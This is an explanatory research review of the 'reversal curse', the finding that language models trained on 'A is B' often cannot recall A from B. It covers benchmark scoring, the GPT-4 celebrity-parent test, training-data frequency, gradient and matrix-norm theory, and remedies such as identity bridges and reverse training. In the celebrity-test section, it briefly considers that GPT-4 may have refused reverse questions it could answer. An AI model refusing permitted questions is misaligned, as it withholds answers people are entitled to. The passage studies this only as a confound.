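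A disputed convention can explain low scores but not, by itself, a gap between the two directions. If a model always follows Wikidata's definition and the answer key always does the opposite, the model gets both Bohr questions wrong and scores zero in both directions. Reversing the whole answer key wouldn't remove Llama's gap either. If its scores were plain accuracies and nearly all its errors were the converse label, 25% and 67% would become roughly 75% and 33%. The gap would be just as large but favour the other direction.

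A gap appears if a model tends to give the same label whichever direction the question asks about. If it answers "father" to both questions about the Bohrs, it gets one right and one wrong. Over many sentences, its two accuracies add up to 100%, and any preference for one label of a pair makes them differ. A model that kept track of direction would score near 100% on both, or near zero on both if it used the opposite convention from the answer key.

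Llama's two scores add up to 92%, which suggests that it mostly ignored the direction of the question and that the labelling convention decided which score was higher. This is only a rough check, because macro-F1 isn't the same as accuracy, and a mixture of right and wrong labels in the key could give a similar total. If Llama did mostly ignore the direction, most of the 43-point gap comes from how the test turns a preference for certain labels into a difference between directions, not from Llama understanding "father" better than "child".

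With the descriptions, which should have cleared up the ambiguity, the gap shrank to 3 points for Llama but grew from 2 points to 45 for Qwen2.5. The near-zero scores for Qwen2.5 and Mistral are also odd, since guessing would get about a third of the answers right. Perhaps these models replied in a form that the scoring program didn't recognise, although a model that consistently used the opposite convention would also score near zero.

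Memory of famous people doesn't explain Llama's gap, because it still scored 20.7% in one direction and 63.7% in the other when Efeoglu and Paschke replaced the names with XXX and YYY. However, the effect varies between datasets. Averaged over models and relations, tail-to-head questions were clearly easier on FewRel. On TekGen there was no significant difference with the original names, and head-to-tail questions were easier with masked names. A fairer test would avoid the phrase "relation from X to Y" and ask the model to complete "Aage is the ... of Niels Bohr".

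### Which hypothesis fits which task?

For facts stored in the weights, the order of the names is the better explanation. Models fail even when the question repeats the trained word, and they also fail on symmetric relations. For facts given in the prompt, the failures come from the meaning of the relation or the notation that expresses it, since order in training can't be the cause. Most of the evidence on facts in the prompt comes from small or old models and awkwardly defined tasks, so a current model may not have the same trouble with an ordinary sentence about a father and son.

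The two difficulties may not be fully independent. *Bilinear Representation Mitigates Reversal Curse and Enables Consistent Model Editing*, a conference paper from 2026, reports that models trained from scratch on artificial networks of relations could infer reverse facts that they had never seen. It credits a "bilinear" internal code, in which a relation works roughly like a matrix M that links the vectors a and b of two entities:

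$$a^{\top} M b = b^{\top} M^{\top} a.$$

The flipped matrix on the right then stands for the converse relation. If a model represents relations this way, learning what "father of" and "son of" mean could help it recall the first name from the second. This is hard to reconcile with the near-zero reverse scores reported by Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, who also trained a model from scratch on thousands of facts in both orders. At the least, knowing that two words are converses doesn't guarantee that a model can use one to recall a fact it learned through the other.

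## How much of the gap comes from how often each order appears in the data?

A page about Tom Cruise will probably name his mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but few texts start with her and go on to name her son. The same is true of most celebrities and their parents. If a model learns facts only in the order it reads them, it will learn many links from famous names to obscure ones and few in the other direction. Berglund and colleagues suggested that this is why GPT-4 failed on questions about real families.

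### The celebrity test

In 2023, Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 to name the parents of the 1,000 most popular celebrities on IMDb. It named the parent 79% of the time, which gave 1,573 pairs of child and parent. They then asked GPT-4 to name a child of each parent. It named the celebrity in at least one of ten tries for only 33% of the pairs.

These percentages aren't directly comparable, because the 79% seems to be out of about 2,000 questions, two for each celebrity, while the 33% is out of the pairs GPT-4 had already got right in the forward direction. On those pairs, GPT-4 scores 100% forward and 33% in reverse. But choosing pairs this way exaggerates the gap, because it leaves out any facts GPT-4 knew only in reverse. Any parent GPT-4 had made up would also have counted against it in reverse.

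The reverse questions were also easier because many celebrities share a surname with a parent, so a model can sometimes guess the child from the surname alone. *How to do your own test of the Reversal Curse* therefore recommends using minor celebrities whose surnames differ from their parents'.

The scoring is also rough. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) uses the same reverse questions and argues that the original scoring doesn't establish whether an answer is correct. One of its questions is "Name a child of Joe Jackson". He had several famous children, but the scoring accepts only the one in the pair.

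The bigger problem is that the two questions differ in more than the order of the names. The forward question starts from a famous name, while the reverse question starts from an obscure one that the model has read less often and that several people may share. One commenter on the paper argued that even an ordinary database search would be harder in reverse, because it would have to check the children of everyone named Mary Lee Pfeiffer to find a famous one. The test does count against the simple explanation that models have trouble producing rare names, because GPT-4 did better on the forward question, where the rare name is the answer.

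GPT-4 may also have refused some reverse questions it could have answered. Berglund and colleagues point out that OpenAI may have trained it not to reveal information about private individuals. They also prompted it to say "I don't know" when it didn't know the answer, and their example was a question about Kathy Pratt, who is not a celebrity. Nearly all the reverse questions were also about people who aren't celebrities, so the prompt may have made refusals more likely.

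To check whether refusals explain the gap, "The Reversal Curse" also tested Llama-1 base models, which Meta had not trained to follow instructions or refuse requests. It measured the probability each model gave the correct name, rather than counting answers. All the models did much better at identifying the parent than the child, so refusals are unlikely to be the main cause. But this doesn't show that frequency is the cause, because nobody counted how often each order appeared in Llama-1's training data either.

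### Newer models

No one seems to have published a re-run of the celebrity test on models from 2025 or 2026, with or without web search. A test with web search would reveal little about the weights, because the search results would put the fact in the prompt. The closest substitute is the benchmark in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, which has 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and tests 13 models without web search.

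Each fact links two things mentioned in a Wikipedia passage. A direct question asks for the one that comes later in the passage, and a reverse question asks for the one that comes first. An automated check against Google Search removed questions with more than one answer, so the benchmark avoids the problem of siblings. Each question has two wordings, and a model has to get both right in more than half of its gradable answers.

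On this test, GPT-5's gap shrank from 9 percentage points to 2 when the model could reason before answering. Reasoning added 19 points to its score on reverse questions and 12 to its score on direct ones. It narrowed the gap for most of the models, including the strongest, but not for Gemini 2.5 Flash or the small Gemma 3 models.

These results don't measure progress since GPT-4, because they use different facts, selected differently. The scores cover only facts that a model could complete in their original Wikipedia context, which favours direct questions, although the pattern was the same without this restriction. Some reverse questions also contain extra clues. "Which film premiered at the 18th Rome Film Festival?" has many answers, so the benchmark adds "directed by Paola Cortellesi". A model could then get from the director to the film without using the festival, and text about directors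 often mentions the director before the film.

*Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni et al., 2026) found that reasoning helps models recall even simple facts that need no logical steps. Part of the benefit comes from writing down related facts that lead to the answer, though made-up facts make a wrong answer more likely. This may be why reasoning helps so much on real reverse questions. A model asked for Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son could list actors and recall each one's mother, which uses only forward links.

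This works less well if the model has learned nothing else about the people. In *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, the training documents for the invented celebrities contained no intermediate steps that a model could use to work out the answer.

### Counting names in the training data

To test the frequency explanation properly, researchers need to know what text a model was trained on. In *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?*, He, He and colleagues (2025) tested it on OLMo 2, a family of models from the research institute Ai2. Ai2 publishes the training data, an 11-terabyte collection called Dolma.

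They took the people and places in Wikidata5M, a subset of Wikidata, searched Dolma for every known name of each one, and added up the matches. They built a compressed index of all of Dolma, which let them count 100 entities in 20 minutes instead of 20 hours. About two-thirds of the entities with English names had fewer than 1,000 mentions, and only about 5% had more than 100,000.

In their test, He and colleagues used four symmetric relations: being married, being siblings, being twin towns and sharing a border. Symmetric relations allow a clean comparison because the two versions of a fact differ only in the order of the names. One pair was "Diego Maradona has a sibling named Raul Maradona" and "Raul Maradona has a sibling named Diego Maradona".

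They asked the model whether each version was true, once as a question and once as a statement. They also tried up to six names for each person or place, which gave up to 36 wordings, and counted the fact as recognised if the model answered yes to any of them. The table shows how often the largest model, OLMo2-32B, recognised marriages and sibling relationships in question form when one name had more than 100,000 mentions and the other was rarer.

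| Mentions of the rarer name | Married, common name first | Married, rarer name first | Siblings, common name first | Siblings, rarer name first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1,000 | 70.9% | 45.0% | 78.6% | 67.5% |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 76.8% | 58.9% | 84.4% | 79.6% |
| 10,000 to 100,000 | 75.2% | 66.2% | 84.3% | 83.6% |

For marriages, the gap fell from 26 points to 9 as the rarer name became more common. For siblings, it fell from 11 points to a statistically insignificant gap of less than 1 point. Twin towns showed a smaller gap in the rarest group, 17.6% against 11.0%. Shared borders showed no significant gap in that group, perhaps because the model recognised only about 14% of those facts in either order. Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose training data are not public, also favoured the version with the common name first.

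When both names had more than 100,000 mentions, He and colleagues found no significant difference between the two orders. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because when both names are famous, the "forward" order is just the one Wikidata happens to record. The model could recognise half of the couples better in one order and half better in the other, and the average difference would still be zero. The steady decline in the table is better evidence because the same column always has the common name first.

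There are two other reasons for caution. All the facts in these results were true, so a model that was more willing to say yes when a famous name came first would produce the same pattern. The study also counted only how often each name appears. He and colleagues conjecture that famous names come first more often because they are more often the subjects of sentences, which is plausible, but they didn't count how often one name comes before the other. Berglund and colleagues had suggested the more direct approach of searching the training data for facts that appear in only one direction.

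The test also differs from the usual reverse query, because the prompt contains both names and the model only has to say whether they belong together. Even so, their order mattered a lot for marriages.

### How ordinary text supplies the missing order

Text can link a later item back to an earlier one without restating the fact in reverse. One way this happens is through a repeated word or phrase, in what *RECALL* (Nwadike, Iklassov et al., 2025) calls a "self-referencing causal cycle". *Overcoming the 'reversal curse' in LLMs with ReCall* (MBZUAI, 2025) gives the chorus of a pop song as an example.

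Nwadike and colleagues demonstrated the idea with a two-layer transformer trained on sequences of numbers, such as 79, 155, 264, 79. After training, the model could start from 264 and get back to 155, the number before it, by predicting 79 and then 155. Both steps follow the training order, because 79 came after 264 and 155 came after 79. The repeated number makes a loop, so the model can reach an earlier number by continuing forwards.

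The loop still worked with up to 64 other tokens on the path back to the repeated number, although the model needed larger vectors to learn the longer paths quickly. It also worked when the necessary links were in different training sequences. But if the repeated number had several possible successors, the model had to choose between them, and it was right half of the time with two successors and a quarter of the time with four. The loop failed completely if another training sequence continued "264, 79" with a different number, because the model then predicted that number.

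These limits matter for real text, where many different words can follow a common phrase. In the university's article, Nwadike says that when such repeats exist and the prompt uses them, "we can guarantee that we will get 100% recall". The failed experiment shows that repetition alone doesn't guarantee full recall.

The group also tested famous songs, speeches and nursery rhymes, treating each title as the repeated phrase. "Star-Spangled Banner", for instance, appears 73 times in the Wikipedia article about the US national anthem. GPT-4 could give the line after "Gave proof through the night that our flag was still there" but not the line before it. Llama 3 405B, Gemini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the same problem with preceding lines.

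Nwadike and colleagues fixed this with a two-step prompt that first asked the model for the lines surrounding the given line, then asked it to pick out the preceding one from its own answer. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B succeeded on every text. This doesn't show that repeated phrases were responsible, because a model that can recite a passage from some earlier point will eventually reach the given line, whether or not anything in the passage repeats. The researchers accept that tracing a model's recall to particular phrases in its training data would take further work.

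Biographies also repeat names, but this may not teach a model to get from the facts to the name. A page about Tom Cruise, for example, mentions him again after it mentions his mother. Allen-Zhu and Li repeated each person's full name at the start of every sentence in their invented biographies, and their models still couldn't name the person from the facts. This is probably because a model can predict a repeated name by copying it from earlier in the text, so training does little to teach it which facts lead to that name. It's unclear why copying didn't also prevent learning in the number sequences, though those were much shorter and simpler.

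If this is right, the useful texts are those that mention the parent before they first mention the celebrity, such as a local news story about Mary Lee Pfeiffer that names her son in the third paragraph.

### Why rare facts stay one-sided

Berglund and colleagues expected the large, varied training data of modern models to hide much of the reversal curse, because useful information tends to appear many times and in different orders. They expected the curse to still show for some of the many people and things that texts seldom mention.

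A simple calculation illustrates this. Suppose that n texts state a fact, and that each has an independent probability p of putting the names in the less common order. The probability that none of them does is

$$(1-p)^n.$$

If each statement of a fact has a 2% chance of using the less common order, a fact stated 1,000 times will almost certainly appear in both orders. A fact stated 100 times has a 13% chance of appearing only in the common order, and a fact stated ten times has an 82% chance. These chances are probably higher in real text, where statements of the same fact aren't independent. For example, a thousand websites that copy the same biography all give the names in the same order.

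Collecting more text increases n for facts already in the data, but it also adds new people, most of whom appear only a few times. A larger corpus therefore covers more facts in both orders but still has facts that it covers in only one. Most of the entities that He and colleagues looked up in 11 terabytes of text were fairly rare, even though all of them were notable enough to be in Wikidata5M, which leaves out most people.

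Rare facts, which are the most likely to lack a reverse statement, are also harder to recall in general. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* compared facts from the least-viewed fifth of its Wikipedia pages with facts from the most-viewed fifth. Gemini 3 Pro could complete 94.5% of the rarer facts and 99.5% of the popular ones in their original context. But without reasoning, it could correctly answer questions about only 63.3% of the rarer facts, compared with 84.6% of the popular ones.

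### What frequency can't explain

*Comprehension Without Competence* (2025) attributes the reversal curse entirely to training data in which "A is B" patterns far outnumber "B is A" patterns. This reasonably explains why a model can name Tom Cruise's mother but not Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son, and why it has no such trouble with two equally famous people whose names appear in both orders.

How often each order appears in the data doesn't explain why reading a fact many times in one order fails to help in the other. Even 100 wordings of each invented fact didn't help GPT-3 answer the reverse questions. If the only problem were that the model had read too little about a fact, reading more should have helped at least slightly in both directions.

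Uneven data makes a model uneven only because training on a fact in one order doesn't carry over to the other. A system that stored each fact as an unordered pair of names could answer questions in both directions even if every text gave the names in the same order. The imbalance in the data would matter much less if training did carry over, and the failure to carry over would rarely show up on real facts if the data were balanced. Because the gap depends on both, it can't sensibly be divided into a percentage from frequency and a percentage from training.

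Seeing other facts in both orders doesn't make up for a missing reversed statement either. Nwadike and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer on thousands of invented pairs, each linked by a relation such as "kicks". The training data included every pair in the forward order and half of them in reverse as well, with the converse relation "is kicked by". The model scored zero when tested on the converse of the remaining pairs.

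## Why does learning to predict B from A not teach a model to predict A from B?

Training on "Uriah Hawthorne composed 'Abyssal Melodies'" makes the title more probable after the name. It could also make the name more probable after the title if both predictions depended on the same weights and each training step changed those weights in a way that helped both.

### What one training step changes

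The simplest possible model shares nothing between predictions. It is a table with a separate score for every ordered pair of names, where s(A→B) is the score for B when the model has just read A. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities:

$$p(B \mid A) = \frac{e^{s(A\to B)}}{\sum_{C} e^{s(A\to C)}}.$$

The loss on "A is B" is −log p(B | A), which is small when B is probable. One step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes the scores like this:

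$$\Delta s(A\to B) = \eta\,\bigl(1 - p(B \mid A)\bigr), \qquad \Delta s(A\to C) = -\eta\, p(C \mid A) \quad \text{for every other } C.$$

If 1,000 names start out equally probable, the first step raises the correct name's score by 0.999η and lowers each of the others by 0.001η. The steps get smaller as p(B | A) approaches 1. The score s(B→A) doesn't appear in the loss, so its gradient is zero and the score doesn't change, however many times the model trains on the fact.

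The sentence trains two other predictions. The model learns to predict A from whatever comes before it, which makes A's name more probable in general but not after B in particular, since B hasn't appeared yet. It also learns to predict what follows B, which is usually just a full stop.

A transformer processes both names with the same attention heads and MLP layers, so an update made for A could affect what the model predicts after B. In a brief sketch of an explanation, Berglund and colleagues suggest that training on "A is B" may change the model's representation of A to include information about B. It would make sense to add information about A to the representation of B too, but they call the update "myopic" because it depends only on predicting B from A, not on any later need to predict A from B. Any benefit to the reverse direction would be a side effect, and their tests on GPT-3 showed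 no sign of one.

Coda-Forno and colleagues tested the argument more directly using masked training. Their models scored 100%, 60% and 86% on reverse queries about three sets of invented facts. When the experimenters never hid the source's name, so that the models never had to predict it, all three scores fell to 0%.

### Capacity is not the obstacle

A model that has learned only the forward direction already contains most of what it needs to answer in reverse. Bayes' rule links the two conditional probabilities:

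$$p(A \mid B) = \frac{p(B \mid A)\,p(A)}{\sum_{A'} p(B \mid A')\,p(A')}.$$

Suppose there are four equally likely composers, and the model gives "Abyssal Melodies" a probability of 0.9 after Hawthorne's name and 0.01 after each of the other three names. Then the probability that Hawthorne composed it is 0.9/0.93, or about 97%.

The denominator in Bayes' rule is a sum over every possible composer, so to use the rule, the model has to consider each one and compare the results. Someone could do this from outside by running the model once for each name, but training a model to predict the title from the name doesn't teach it to do this search itself. Bayes' rule also gives only the probability that Hawthorne's name came first in a sentence of the trained form. The model would still have to know that "'Abyssal Melodies' was composed by" should be completed with the same name.

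Backward prediction isn't much harder than forward prediction if a model trains on it. A text's probability is the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it, or equally given the tokens after it, so a perfect model would have the same total loss in both directions. *Arrows of Time for Large Language Models* (Papadopoulos, Wenger and Hongler, 2024) compared how well models learn to predict the next token and the previous one. In large enough models, the researchers found a small difference that was consistent across languages and model sizes, which they attribute to sparsity and computational complexity. A difference this small can't explain why a model scores 96.7% in one direction and almost nothing in the other.

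Storage space isn't the problem either. *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* (Huang, Nichani and colleagues, 2026) describes an MLP layer that can return any member of a triple from the other two. A triple consists of a subject, a relation and an answer, such as Jack, "was born in" and Boston. Each subject, relation and answer has its own vector of length 1, at right angles to all the others, and the layer receives the sum of two of these vectors.

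For each pair of a subject and an answer, the layer has three hidden units. One responds to Jack and "was born in" by producing Boston, one responds to Jack and Boston by producing the relation, and one responds to Boston and "was born in" by producing Jack. Each unit squares its input. If the layer receives Boston and "was born in", the last of these units matches both, so its input is 2 and it adds 4 to the score for Jack. Units that match only one of the two add 1, and no other item's total exceeds 2. (This assumes that only one person in the data was born in Boston.)

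So an MLP layer can store a fact in a way that allows recall in every direction. But Huang, Nichani and colleagues chose these weights by hand and gave each direction its own unit. Their construction gives no reason to expect that learning the unit that produces Boston would also create the one that produces Jack.

### Weight asymmetry

Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics*, turned the gradient argument into theorems about two small models. In the first, called a bilinear model, each token has a fixed vector, and the score for y after x is

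$$x^{\top}\Theta\, y,$$

where Θ is the matrix that training adjusts. If the vectors are one-hot (all zeros except for a single 1), the score for token j after token i is simply the entry Θᵢⱼ. Training on i followed by j raises Θᵢⱼ but not Θⱼᵢ, as in the table of scores.

Their theorem covers a slightly harder case, in which the vectors are random and therefore only nearly at right angles. Each update then disturbs the other scores a little. The training data contain many pairs in both orders and one pair in the forward order only. If L is the training loss and L_rev is the loss on the missing reverse sequence, then at every time t during training, with high probability,

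$$\frac{L_{\text{rev}}(t)}{L_{\text{rev}}(0)} \ \ge\ \left(\frac{L(t)}{L(0)}\right)^{\varepsilon}.$$

Here ε can be arbitrarily small if the vectors have enough dimensions. With ε = 0.01, training could cut the loss in the trained direction to a thousandth of its starting value while the loss in the reverse direction stayed above 93% of its starting value.

The second model is a one-layer transformer that reads three-token sequences, either "A → B" or "B ← A". The arrows stand for a relation and its converse. Zhu, Huang and colleagues prove that the probability of the right answer approaches 1 for sequences in the training data. For reverse sequences missing from that data, the probability never exceeds 1/M, where M is the vocabulary size, even though the model sees many other pairs in both orders.

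This result depends largely on the assumptions. Each entity is a single token with nothing in common with any other, and the trainable weights start at zero. The last token of the prompt, the arrow, doesn't attend to itself, so the model's prediction depends only on the entity, not the relation. If B has only appeared at the end of sequences, its row of weights is still zero, and the model gives every token the same probability of following it. Such a model cannot store a general rule that one arrow reverses the other.

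Zhu, Huang and colleagues therefore also trained ordinary multi-layer transformers, which could in principle learn such a rule. The main one had 24 layers and a vocabulary of 800 tokens. Its training data contained 140 pairs in both orders and 60 in only one. Over ten runs, it learned the training sequences almost perfectly but did no better than chance on the missing orders of those 60 pairs. Given a single entity, it assigned the partner a large score in the orders it was trained on and a score close to zero in the others.

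The same analysis predicts that a one-layer model will fail to chain facts. If it learns "A leads to B" and "B leads to C" from separate sequences, it doesn't become more likely to answer C when asked what A leads to indirectly. Zhu, Huang and colleagues point out that if the loss treated both orders alike to fix the asymmetry, a model trained on "John is tall" might learn to write "tall is John". By contrast, Jeon and colleagues prove that masked training on "A is B" does strengthen the weight from B to A in a one-layer model.

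### Does the proof depend on a shortcut?

One simplification in this theory matters. A real attention head has a value matrix, which determines what it reads from a token, and an output matrix, which determines how that affects the prediction. Zhu, Huang and colleagues merged the two into one matrix. Theorists often do this because the merged model can represent the same functions.

However, the merged model doesn't learn the same things. In *Generalization or Hallucination?*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained one-layer models on symbols for 80 people, their 20 cities and their languages. Four people lived in each city, but the training data gave the language of only one of them. The merged model and the model with separate matrices both fitted the training data perfectly. The model with separate matrices also correctly predicted the languages of the other 60 people, while the merged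 model gave every language the same score for them.

A proof about a merged matrix could therefore predict a failure that a real transformer doesn't have. Ma and colleagues checked this by analysing a one-layer model with separate value and output matrices. They found that ordinary forward training still fails to teach the reverse prediction, but a small addition to the training data can fix this.

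### Two couples

Suppose that Alice is married to Bob and Carol is married to Dan, and that the model learns only who the husbands are. The product of its output and value matrices is a matrix W, in which each column belongs to a name in the question and each row to a possible answer. W has four blocks:

| Answer | Question names a wife | Question names a husband |
|---|---|---|
| A wife | wife to herself | husband to wife (reverse) |
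| A husband | wife to husband (forward) | husband to himself |

With the names in the order Alice, Carol, Bob, Dan, training on "Alice's husband is Bob" and "Carol's husband is Dan" produces this pattern:

$$W_{\text{forward}} = \left[\begin{array}{cc|cc} 0 & 0 & 0 & 0\\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 0\\ \hline 1 & 0 & 0 & 0\\ 0 & 1 & 0 & 0 \end{array}\right]$$

The full solution also has a column for the relation and constants that raise or lower a whole block. These help determine whether the model names a wife or a husband, but they don't affect the choice between Alice and Carol.

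When the model is asked who Bob's wife is, its answer depends on the third column, which is Bob's. The entries for Alice and Carol in that column are equal, so the model can narrow the answer to the wives but can't pick out Bob's. Ma and colleagues measure this with the margin, the right answer's score minus a wrong answer's score. They prove in Theorem 3.3 that after forward training the margin between the right wife and any other is exactly zero.

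The addition that fixes this is the "identity bridge", a set of statements that map each entity to itself, such as "The name of Alice is Alice" and "The name of Bob is Bob". These fill the two blocks on the diagonal, and the reverse block then fills up as well:

$$W_{\text{bridge}} = \left[\begin{array}{cc|cc} 1 & 0 & g & 0\\ 0 & 1 & 0 & g\\ \hline 1 & 0 & 1 & 0\\ 0 & 1 & 0 & 1 \end{array}\right], \qquad g > 0.$$

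In Bob's column, Alice now scores g higher than Carol. According to Theorem 3.4, the reverse margin is positive for every couple, even though no training statement goes from a husband to his wife.

The theorems assume that the model pays equal attention to the name and the relation, and that each person has a single vector whether the name is in the question or the answer. According to the "binding" explanation of the reversal curse, trained networks fail to achieve this second condition. The theorems also assume that the vector for "wife" is exactly minus the vector for "husband", so the two cancel out and the identity relation is zero. Ma and colleagues defend this choice by pointing to word vectors, where directions often correspond to relations, but it gives the model some knowledge of converses from the start. This makes Theorem 3.3 more striking, because forward training fails even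 with this help.

### Why the empty block fills up

The training data doesn't require g to be positive. A matrix with g = 0 fits the forward facts and the identity statements, as do many other matrices, so the result depends on which one gradient descent reaches.

Once a model gets every training example right, it can keep lowering its loss by making all its weights larger. The weights therefore keep growing, and what matters is their relative size. In this model, gradient descent tends towards the weights that separate right answers from wrong ones by a given margin with the smallest possible sum of squares. Because W is a product of two matrices, that means making its nuclear norm small:

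$$\|W\|_{*} = \min_{W_O W_V^{\top} = W} \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\|W_O\|_F^2 + \|W_V\|_F^2\right).$$

The terms on the right are the sums of the squared weights in the output and value matrices. The nuclear norm is also the sum of the matrix's singular values, each of which is roughly the strength of one independent pattern linking inputs to outputs. A matrix with a low nuclear norm tends to have few such patterns, which are reused where possible.

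The entries for Alice and Bob alone are enough to show the effect. After forward training, they form a two-by-two matrix with a reverse entry g that could take any value:

$$\left\|\begin{bmatrix} 0 & g\\ 1 & 0 \end{bmatrix}\right\|_{*} = 1 + |g|.$$

The forward link and the reverse link are separate patterns, so adding the second one only increases the total, and training leaves g at zero. With the identity statements, the matrix becomes

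$$\begin{bmatrix} 1 & g\\ 1 & 1 \end{bmatrix},$$

which has a nuclear norm of √5, or about 2.24, when g is 0, but only 2 when g is 1. Filling in the missing corner makes the matrix simpler. Its two columns become identical, so a single pattern does the work of two: Alice and Bob each evoke both members of the couple, and the relation decides which one to name.

The full problem has other requirements, such as keeping "Bob" ahead of "Alice" when the question is about Bob's own name, so the best value of g is not generally 1, but Ma and colleagues prove that it is above zero. With a single merged matrix, gradient descent would instead keep the sum of the squared entries of W small. For Alice and Bob that sum is 3 + g², which is lowest when g is 0. By that reasoning, the bridge wouldn't work in the merged model, which may be why the earlier theory made the failure look so hard to avoid.

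To check the theory, Ma and colleagues trained a one-layer model on ten pairs. Without the bridge, the correct reverse answer ranked no higher than before training. With the bridge, the model got all ten reverse answers right, and the learned matrices had the blocks the theory predicted.

### Tests on a pretrained model

The bridge was less successful in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the model that Ma and colleagues fine-tuned on invented couples. Adding plain identity sentences like "The name of Alice is Alice" didn't help at all. The model began to answer reverse queries only when the researchers rewrote the statements about the wives:

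| Question | Answer | Use |
|---|---|---|
| The name of Alice's husband is? | Bob | training, six copies |
| The wife of Alice's husband is? | Alice | training |
| The name of Bob is? | Bob | training |
| The wife of Bob is? | Alice | test |

This data raised reverse accuracy from near zero to about 50%, and repeating the forward fact in it helped a lot.

Accuracy fell sharply as names got longer. The 50% figure is for ordinary names like "Sophia", which the model reads as two tokens. When Ma and colleagues used numbers such as "34" as names, each a single token, accuracy was nearly 100%. With three-token names like "Catalina", it was only about 10%. The theory assumes one token per name, so it doesn't explain this drop. Most real full names have more than three tokens, so the 10% figure is more relevant to real facts than the 100%.

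Part of the remaining failure comes from models learning to copy a name from the question. The answer to "The wife of Alice's husband is?" is Alice, so a model can get it right by copying. When asked for Bob's wife, a model that has learned to copy answers "Bob". Ma and colleagues found that the copying rate rose to nearly 100% within a few training steps, fell to about 10% by step 200, and then slowly rose again while the model was learning the reverse facts. With the plain identity sentences, it reached about 60%.

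The results also depended on weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every step. Reverse accuracy was 12% with weight decay set to 0.15, 55% at 0.30 and 33% at 0.45. Such an effect fits the theory, because weight decay also favours a low nuclear norm, though too much seems to lower accuracy. Ma and colleagues also kept all the sentences about each couple in the same batch, which ordinary training on mixed text wouldn't do.

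### Do the rewritten questions give the answer away?

Ma and colleagues say the identity bridge adds no information about how the entities are related. This is true of "The name of Alice is Alice". It's also true, in a sense, of "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice", because anyone who knows what the words mean and assumes that each person has one spouse can tell that the sentence is true.

But to use the second sentence, the model only has to replace "Alice's husband" with "Bob", which requires much less than understanding converses. If Alice's husband is Bob, and the wife of Alice's husband is Alice, then the wife of Bob is Alice. The same substitution works with an unrelated word. If the dentist of Alice's husband is Alice, then Bob's dentist is Alice. "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" already states the reverse fact about Bob, with a description in place of his name.

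Ma and colleagues support this reading by proving that their reversal task is equivalent to the kind of inference in the experiment with cities and languages. "Alice's husband" and "Bob" have the same name, just as two people might live in the same city, so the model applies what it has learned about the wife of one to the other. *Generalization or Hallucination?* shows that models learn this way whether or not the inference is justified. Five pretrained models learned arbitrary links, such as one between where people live and which programming language they use, and applied them to new people, though usually less reliably than the real link between cities and languages.

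The rewritten sentences also meet the condition that Coda-Forno and colleagues identified, because the model has to predict the source's name. Training on "The name of Alice's husband is Bob" presumably leads the model to represent "Alice's husband" similarly to "Bob". Training it to produce "Alice" from that representation is then close to training it to produce "Alice" from "Bob". If so, the gradient argument still holds once it is slightly amended to say that the model needs practice in predicting A from B or from something it represents in nearly the same way.

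So the rewritten questions do convey the converse indirectly, but no training sentence puts Bob's name before Alice's. The model still learned to produce Alice's name from Bob's about half the time. A useful control would include bridge sentences for only half of the couples. If the model also improved on the other half, it would have learned something general about wives and husbands, rather than an indirect version of each fact.

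### Is the failure inherent in autoregressive models?

Zhu, Huang and colleagues suggest that a model might need to see B follow A in the same training sequence before it can predict B from A. The Llama experiment is a counterexample, because the model was trained with ordinary next-token prediction and saw no sentences with the names in reverse order. Left-to-right prediction therefore doesn't always cause this failure. The experiment is still consistent with the weaker claim that a fact stated in one order teaches only that order when nothing else in the data connects the two names.

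*Bilinear Representation Mitigates Reversal Curse and Enables Consistent Model Editing* seems to challenge even the weaker claim, because its training data contain no roundabout sentences. The researchers generated 1,000 families of ten people and trained transformers from scratch on short statements such as "Emily Scott Wall husband Julian Scott Wall". The training data included all 36 facts about the relationships in each family for half of the families. For the other half, the researchers left out who everyone's mother and father were and tested the models on those facts.

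The paper reports on 27 models, three at each of nine settings of weight decay, all of which learned the training data perfectly. With weight decay below 1, every model did badly on the missing facts. At higher settings, some models got nearly all of them right and others still failed, depending on the random seed. The paper concludes that the reversal curse results from too little regularisation, meaning too little pressure on the model to find a simple solution, rather than from an inherent limitation. The effect of weight decay fits well with the account based on nuclear norm.

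However, the names in these families make the task easier. Everyone in a family has the same middle and last names, and the statements always give these before the name the model has to predict. A model could store the whole family tree under "Scott Wall" and look up Cory Scott Wall's father there, using only forward links. Knowing the family isn't enough, since each family has three fathers and a guess would be right a third of the time, so the successful models must also have learned how the relations fit together. But the shared names gave them a cue, so they didn't have to recall a name using only another name that had always come after it.

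This probably explains why Coda-Forno and colleagues got near-zero scores from their own model trained from scratch. Their 1,000 entities had no family names, and the missing reverse fact didn't follow from a small, regular structure like a family tree. Alternatively, their model may just have needed more weight decay. Repeating the family experiment with unrelated names for every person would help separate the two explanations.

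## Which changes to training supply the missing direction?

If models fail on reverse queries because they never practise predicting the source from the target, then giving them that practice should help, and training changes that leave it out should not. Most researchers who have tried new training methods wanted to fix the reversal curse, but their results also test this explanation.

### Training on reversed text

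The most direct remedy is to train on each text twice, once as written and once backwards. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, compared several ways of doing this. Applied to the earlier sentence about Ruth and Simon, they give:

| Method | Training text |
|---|---|
| None | Ruth Adler is the mother of Simon Crane |
| Reverse every word | Crane Simon of mother the is Adler Ruth |
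| Reverse, keeping names intact | Simon Crane of mother the is Ruth Adler |
| Reverse random segments | of Simon Crane / the mother / Ruth Adler is |

Keeping names intact requires a separate program to find them first. The last method avoids this by cutting the text at random places, different each time, and putting a marker (here a slash) between the pieces. The model still predicts from left to right. It can tell reversed text from ordinary text by its odd grammar, so Golovneva and colleagues compare reversed text to a second language.

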